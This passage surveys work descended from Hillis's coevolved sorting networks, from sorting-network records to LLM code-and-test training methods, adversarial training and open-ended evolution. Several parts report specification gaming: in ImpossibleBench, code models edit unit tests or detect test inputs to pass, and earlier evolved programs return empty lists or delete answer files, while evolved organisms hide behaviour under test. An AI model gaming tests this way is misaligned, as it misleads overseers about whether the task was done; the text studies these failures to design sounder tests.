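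His comparison changed both the location of the tests and their number, from nine to 2,500. Since nine random points also did better than all 676, some of the difference may come from the smaller sample. A version with nine evolving tests picked from anywhere on the grid would have separated the two effects. Selection and mating also remained local in all five versions, so the thesis does not show how coevolution would have done without a grid. *The role of speciation in spatial coevolutionary function approximation* (2007) still described the reason for the grid's success as not fully understood.

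### Sorting networks since 1990

Evolutionary methods eventually broke the record for sorting networks with 13 inputs, though not for those with 16. In 1995 Hugues Juillé found a 13-input network with 45 comparators, which Cartlidge says improved on a 25-year-old record. Cartlidge and Bullock class Juillé's method as coevolutionary.

Green's 60-comparator network is still the smallest known for 16 inputs. A November 2025 version of Dobbelaere's table includes another network of that size, which a computer search found. Its last three rounds are identical to Green's, but its first three connect all 16 lines, while Green's divide them into two groups of eight with no comparators between the groups. A search can therefore reach 60 comparators without the opening that Hillis supplied. The table also lists a 61-comparator network, the same size as Hillis's best, with a depth of 9 instead of 10.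 No 16-input network can have a smaller depth.

OEIS's *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network* records a conjecture that 60 comparators is the minimum for 16 inputs. According to the University of Southern Denmark's *Optimal size*, the work of Codish and colleagues on nine and ten inputs raised the lower limit for 16 from 51 to 53. Harder's proof that 12 inputs need 39 comparators raised it to 55, because under a rule of Van Voorhis's, which *Optimal sorting networks* also cites, each additional input up to the sixteenth requires at least four more.

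Dobbelaere's table still gave 55 in November 2025. The same rule produces the current figure of 57 if Juillé's 45 comparators are the minimum for 13 inputs. However, *Optimal sorting networks* still listed 43 and 44 as possible minimums in August 2026.

In Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* (2026), AI agents matched the record of 180 comparators for sorting 31 inputs and found a network of 179 that failed to sort only one of about 2.1 billion patterns of 0s and 1s. The agent that set up the task had reversed the scoring so that smaller networks ranked lower, and none of the system's checks detected the mistake.

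## Evolving tests in machine learning and AI coding

Hillis was troubled by tests so easy that they could not separate good sorting networks from better ones. He did not report any network that cheated, and sorting networks have little scope to cheat because their comparators only move values around. The output always contains the same values as the input, so only their order needs checking. An ordinary program can return anything, so researchers who evolve or train programs also face the problem that a program may pass its tests without doing the task. Treating parasites as a remedy for this problem is a later interpretation of Hillis's work.

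### Programs that exploit weak tests

The best-known example also involves sorting. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the researchers stored the correct output in files and scored programs by how closely their output matched it. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and every other program.

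Parasites like Hillis's would not have caught the program that returns an empty list, because they supply the test inputs and this program gives the same output for every input. The fault was in the rule for judging outputs, which people had to correct. Lehman and colleagues do not cite Hillis.

Better inputs do help when the rule for judging is sound but the tests leave gaps. In his doctoral thesis, Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, gives the example of a program that must classify triangles from the lengths of their sides a, b and c. The correct answer is 0 for no triangle, 1 for three different sides, 2 for two equal sides and 3 for three equal sides. The formula a + b − c passes all four of the tests in his example, although it has nothing to do with the task. A fifth test, added here, exposes it:

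| Sides | Correct answer | a + b − c |
|---|---|---|
| 5, −2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 (added) | 3 | 2 |

Language models that write code also exploit weak tests. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures this with coding tasks whose unit tests contradict the written instructions. (A unit test runs code on one input and compares the result with an expected answer.) A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures cheating. Leading models often passed, in some cases by editing the tests or writing code that recognised the test inputs. More capable models generally cheated more. New inputs would expose code that recognises the old ones, but they would not stop a model from editing the tests.

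### Programs and tests evolved from a specification

In *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification* (2007), Arcuri and Yao applied the idea of parasites to ordinary programs. They rewarded programs for passing unit tests and tests for making programs fail. Arcuri and Yao reported success on four problems, and Arcuri's thesis extended the work to seven. The thesis cites Hillis's sorting networks as one of the first uses of competitive coevolution.

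Their tests did not need expected answers because they checked outputs against a formal specification, which states in logic what must be true of a program's result. If a sorting program receives 4, 3, 2, 1 and returns 1, 4, 2, 3, the specification shows that this is wrong because 4 comes before 2, and nobody has to work out the sorted list. The specification also allows partial credit. If two values a and b should be equal but differ, the program gets a penalty of |a − b| plus a constant, and the penalty is zero only when they match. Evolution can then favour a program that is nearly right over one that is far off.

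This keeps the tests as reliable as Hillis's, as long as the specification is complete. A specification that required only an ordered output would accept an empty list. Specifications also take effort to write. Arcuri and Yao said in 2007 that writing one was usually easier than writing the program, but in 2009 Arcuri conceded that it might be harder. He got good results only for small programs.

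### Tests written by language models

A language model usually works from a description in ordinary English, without a formal specification. When it writes a unit test, it has to supply the expected output as well as the input, and that output may be wrong. Hillis did not have this problem because the correct output was always the input in sorted order, so a parasite's tests could be too easy but not incorrect.

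Wrong tests are especially harmful under Hillis's scoring. Every program fails a test with an impossible answer, so the test gets the highest score and multiplies. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward to prevent this. In its method, CURE, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program counts as correct if it passes the tests that already exist for the problem. If every correct program passes a new test, the test earns a point for each incorrect program that fails it. If any correct program fails the new test, the test loses a point for each incorrect program that passes it.

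Suppose that 6 of the 16 programs are correct and 10 are not:

| New test | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | Score with a point per failure | Score in CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and useful | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong, with an impossible answer | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Wrong, repeating a common mistake | 0 | 4 | 12 | −4 |

The last kind of test is the most harmful because it favours incorrect programs over correct ones. After training, the model can write several programs and a set of tests, then keep the program that passes the most tests. Let p be the share of tests that are right, q the chance that an incorrect program passes a right test, and r the chance that it passes a wrong one. If correct programs always fail wrong tests, a test favours a correct program over an incorrect one with probability p(1 − q), and the incorrect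 one with probability (1 − p)r. When the first probability is larger, and there are enough independent tests, the correct program will almost certainly pass more of them.

In one experiment with CURE, q was 36.5% and r was 9.1%. At those rates, the method would work in principle even if only slightly more than one test in eight were right. But real tests are not independent. If a model misreads the problem, the same mistake may appear in many of its tests and in its programs.

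CURE raised the share of generated tests that were correct by 37.8 percentage points on average, and the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt by 5.3 points. Many tests were still wrong. With the smaller of the two standard models, which has 7 billion parameters, 45.6% of tests for problems from the Codeforces programming contests were correct, up from 18.9%. CURE does not need correct programs to learn from, but it still needs correct tests, a dependence that the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also points out.

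*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Hillis's arrangement because it trains two separate models with opposing goals. One writes programs, and the other reads each program and writes tests to break it. The models are separate because a single model in both roles could collude with itself by writing trivial tests for its own code. A correct reference program checks every test and replaces any wrong answer. The test writer's reward depends equally on whether its tests were valid as written and on how difficult they are. Rewarding difficulty alone lowered a combined measure of the tests' accuracy and power to find faults from 7.14 to 3.94.

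Neither CURE nor Code-A1 cites Hillis, but some of the Code-A1 results bear on the question he left open. One program for finding three numbers that add up to zero had passed every human-written test, although it mishandled repeated values. The test writer learned to produce lists full of repeats, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the fault. When the test writer could not read the programs it was trying to break, the smallest code model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 56.95% to 55.00%. This fits Pagie and Mitchell's finding that aiming tests at particular faults matters.

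Another comparison suggests that the tests need not keep changing. The researchers froze tests from the trained test writer and used them to train a new code model, which scored 56.75%, compared with 56.23% for training on tests written by people. All these differences are small, but on this evidence most of the benefit came from better tests and little from changing them during training.

Code-A1 also keeps a list of tests that programs have failed, much as Rosin and Belew kept old champions, and uses it to stop old faults from returning. Unlike their method, it deletes a test once the current programs pass it. A fault that came back later would go unnoticed until the test writer found it again.

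Other methods try to do without a reference program or a full set of correct tests. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs many generated programs on many generated tests and looks for a group of programs and tests that agree with one another. A test earns a reward if a program from this group passes it, and a further reward if slightly damaged copies of that program fail it. As in disengagement, the model has nothing to learn from problems on which nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail, so the method discards these before training.

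Agreement between programs and tests is a risky substitute for correctness, because both can contain the same mistake. Fan and colleagues found that their fixed rules for choosing the group became less reliable as the model changed. Without any correct answers, their method improved one model's code generation by up to 14.5% relative to its starting performance. Using as few as ten problems with known answers to adjust the rule during training raised the gain to 21.6%.

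*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) treats each generated test as weak evidence. The system keeps populations of programs and tests, and gives each program and test a probability of being correct, starting at 20%. It treats only the one to three worked examples in the problem statement as certainly correct. With the paper's settings, and before applying a factor that slows the updates, passing one of these examples multiplies a program's odds of being correct by 5. Passing a new generated test multiplies them by only about 1.17, and failing one by about 0.95. A mistaken test can therefore do little harm until programs that pass the worked examples have also passed it.

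Silva and Perera credit Hillis with showing that evolving tests can free a search from local optima, which is more than his 1990 paper established. Their own experiment comes closer to the comparison he left out. On 37 hard problems, evolving the programs against fixed tests solved 44.1%, and evolving the tests as well solved 49.6%, a difference of about two problems. With only three runs of each version, and standard deviations of 7.8 and 5.6 points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

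*ACE* (2026) avoids wrong answers by asking the model only for test inputs, as Arcuri and Yao did. But it has no specification for judging the outputs, so it relies on how the programs behave when they run.

A test writer may also become too specialised in finding its training partner's faults, like the overspecialised hosts in earlier experiments. *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends freezing the test writer after training and testing it on new tasks, on faulty programs from other sources and on code from other families of models.

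### Adversarial training and generative adversarial networks

Adversarial training means training a system on inputs chosen or generated to make it fail. In image recognition, the host is a neural network that classifies pictures, and the parasite is a small change to a picture that makes the network classify it wrongly. Training minimises the average, over all pictures x with labels y, of

max L(x + d, y), taken over all changes d no larger than a set limit,

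where L measures the network's error. The limit does the job of the specification in Arcuri and Yao's work. If the change is too small for a person to notice, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the test's answer remains right.

The main difference from Hillis's method is the use of gradients, which show how much the error would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. A simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 at random typically moves the total by about 0.01, but choosing each direction from the gradient moves it by 1. Evolution would have to find such a combination of changes by mutation and selection. Hillis could not have used gradients directly, because a comparator either connects two lines or does not, so it cannot be changed slightly.

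Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. Each consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a picture is real. The discriminator is trained to raise the average of log D for real pictures plus the average of log(1 − D) for artificial ones, and the generator is trained to lower this sum. We can regard the generator as the host and the discriminator as the parasite, though each acts as a test for the other. The discriminator learns its rule for judging outputs, whereas Hillis's rule was fixed.

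These networks can also disengage. When the discriminator gives every artificial picture a near-zero probability of being real, small changes to a picture hardly affect log(1 − D), and the generator gets almost no guidance. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a different formula for the generator early in training.

The resemblance to Hillis's work does not come from direct influence. Adversarial training grew out of a 2013 report by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that tiny changes to pictures could fool image classifiers. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks does not cite Hillis but discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 method of setting parts of a neural network against each other. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later combined the two traditions in Lipizzaner, a 2018 system that places generators and discriminators on a grid with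 joined edges, like Hillis's, and trains each against its neighbours. One aim was to keep generators from producing only a few kinds of output, a loss of variety similar to the one Hillis saw in his runs without parasites.

### Problems that become harder over time

Hillis's task had a fixed goal, and his tests could draw on at most 65,519 unsorted patterns of 0s and 1s. Research on open-endedness removes that limit by studying processes that can keep producing new and harder problems, along with their solutions. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. It accepts a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tries walkers from one course on another. POET produced walkers that could complete courses the same learning method could not solve when it started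 on them directly.

PAIRED, from 2020, measures difficulty by comparing two learners. If a program that designs mazes scored a point for every failure, it could wall off the exit. PAIRED adds a second learner on the designer's side, and the designer's reward is this learner's score minus the first learner's. With a score of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for failing, the designer gets 0 − 0 = 0 for an impossible maze, 1 − 1 = 0 for an easy one, and 1 − 0 = 1 for one that only the second learner can solve. Learners trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random mazes or against a designer that scored for every failure. Like CURE, PAIRED avoids rewarding impossible tests by giving points for a failure only if another program can pass the test.

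*Digital Red Queen* (2026), which cites Hillis, uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model must produce a program that beats all the earlier winners, which makes it harder for old strategies to return. Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written opponents that they had not met during evolution. Winning the game is the whole task, so there is no separate rule for judging answers that could be wrong.

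### Hillis on understanding and trust

Hillis was less concerned with wrong tests than with programs that nobody understood. In *Close To The Singularity* (1996), he called one evolved sorting program "obscure" and "weird" but said he trusted it because he had tested it and because it came from a line of hundreds of thousands of programs that had all done the job. He said people might be frightened by an evolved program flying an aircraft, but a human pilot is also a product of evolution, and passengers trust pilots without knowing how their brains work. He had less confidence in the aircraft, which engineers had designed in detail.

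The argument is sound for a 16-input sorting network, because passing all 65,519 necessary tests proves that the network works, and an explanation would add nothing to that proof. There is no such list of tests for an autopilot, so random testing can only put an upper bound on its probability of failure. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one flight in a million, we would need about three million test flights without a failure, and those flights would have to resemble the ones it will make later.

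A long line of successful ancestors shows only that they passed the tests they faced. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. When he made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, some organisms used their faster method only at random, so some of them still passed the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the normal environment.

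The comparison with pilots is also weaker because examiners have no experience with the mistakes of a newly evolved program, which may be quite unlike a person's. Pilots' examinations are incomplete too, but examiners know from long experience what mistakes people make and can design tests to look for them.

Hillis doubted that better access to a program's workings would solve this. In a 2016 interview for Web of Stories, he pointed out that biologists know all of the few hundred nerve cells in a small roundworm, and every connection between them, but still cannot explain how it works.

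In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, another part of the interview, Hillis said he now had access to millions of times more computing power than in his early experiments. He thought coevolution with parasites could produce an intelligence, but said "it hasn't been done". Methods that set learners against each other have since become common, but the ones that write code differ greatly from what he had in mind. BACE, for instance, keeps at most 15 programs, starts with 20 tests, runs for ten generations and uses a trained language model to make the changes. Hillis used 65,536 networks, tens of thousands of generations and random mutation.
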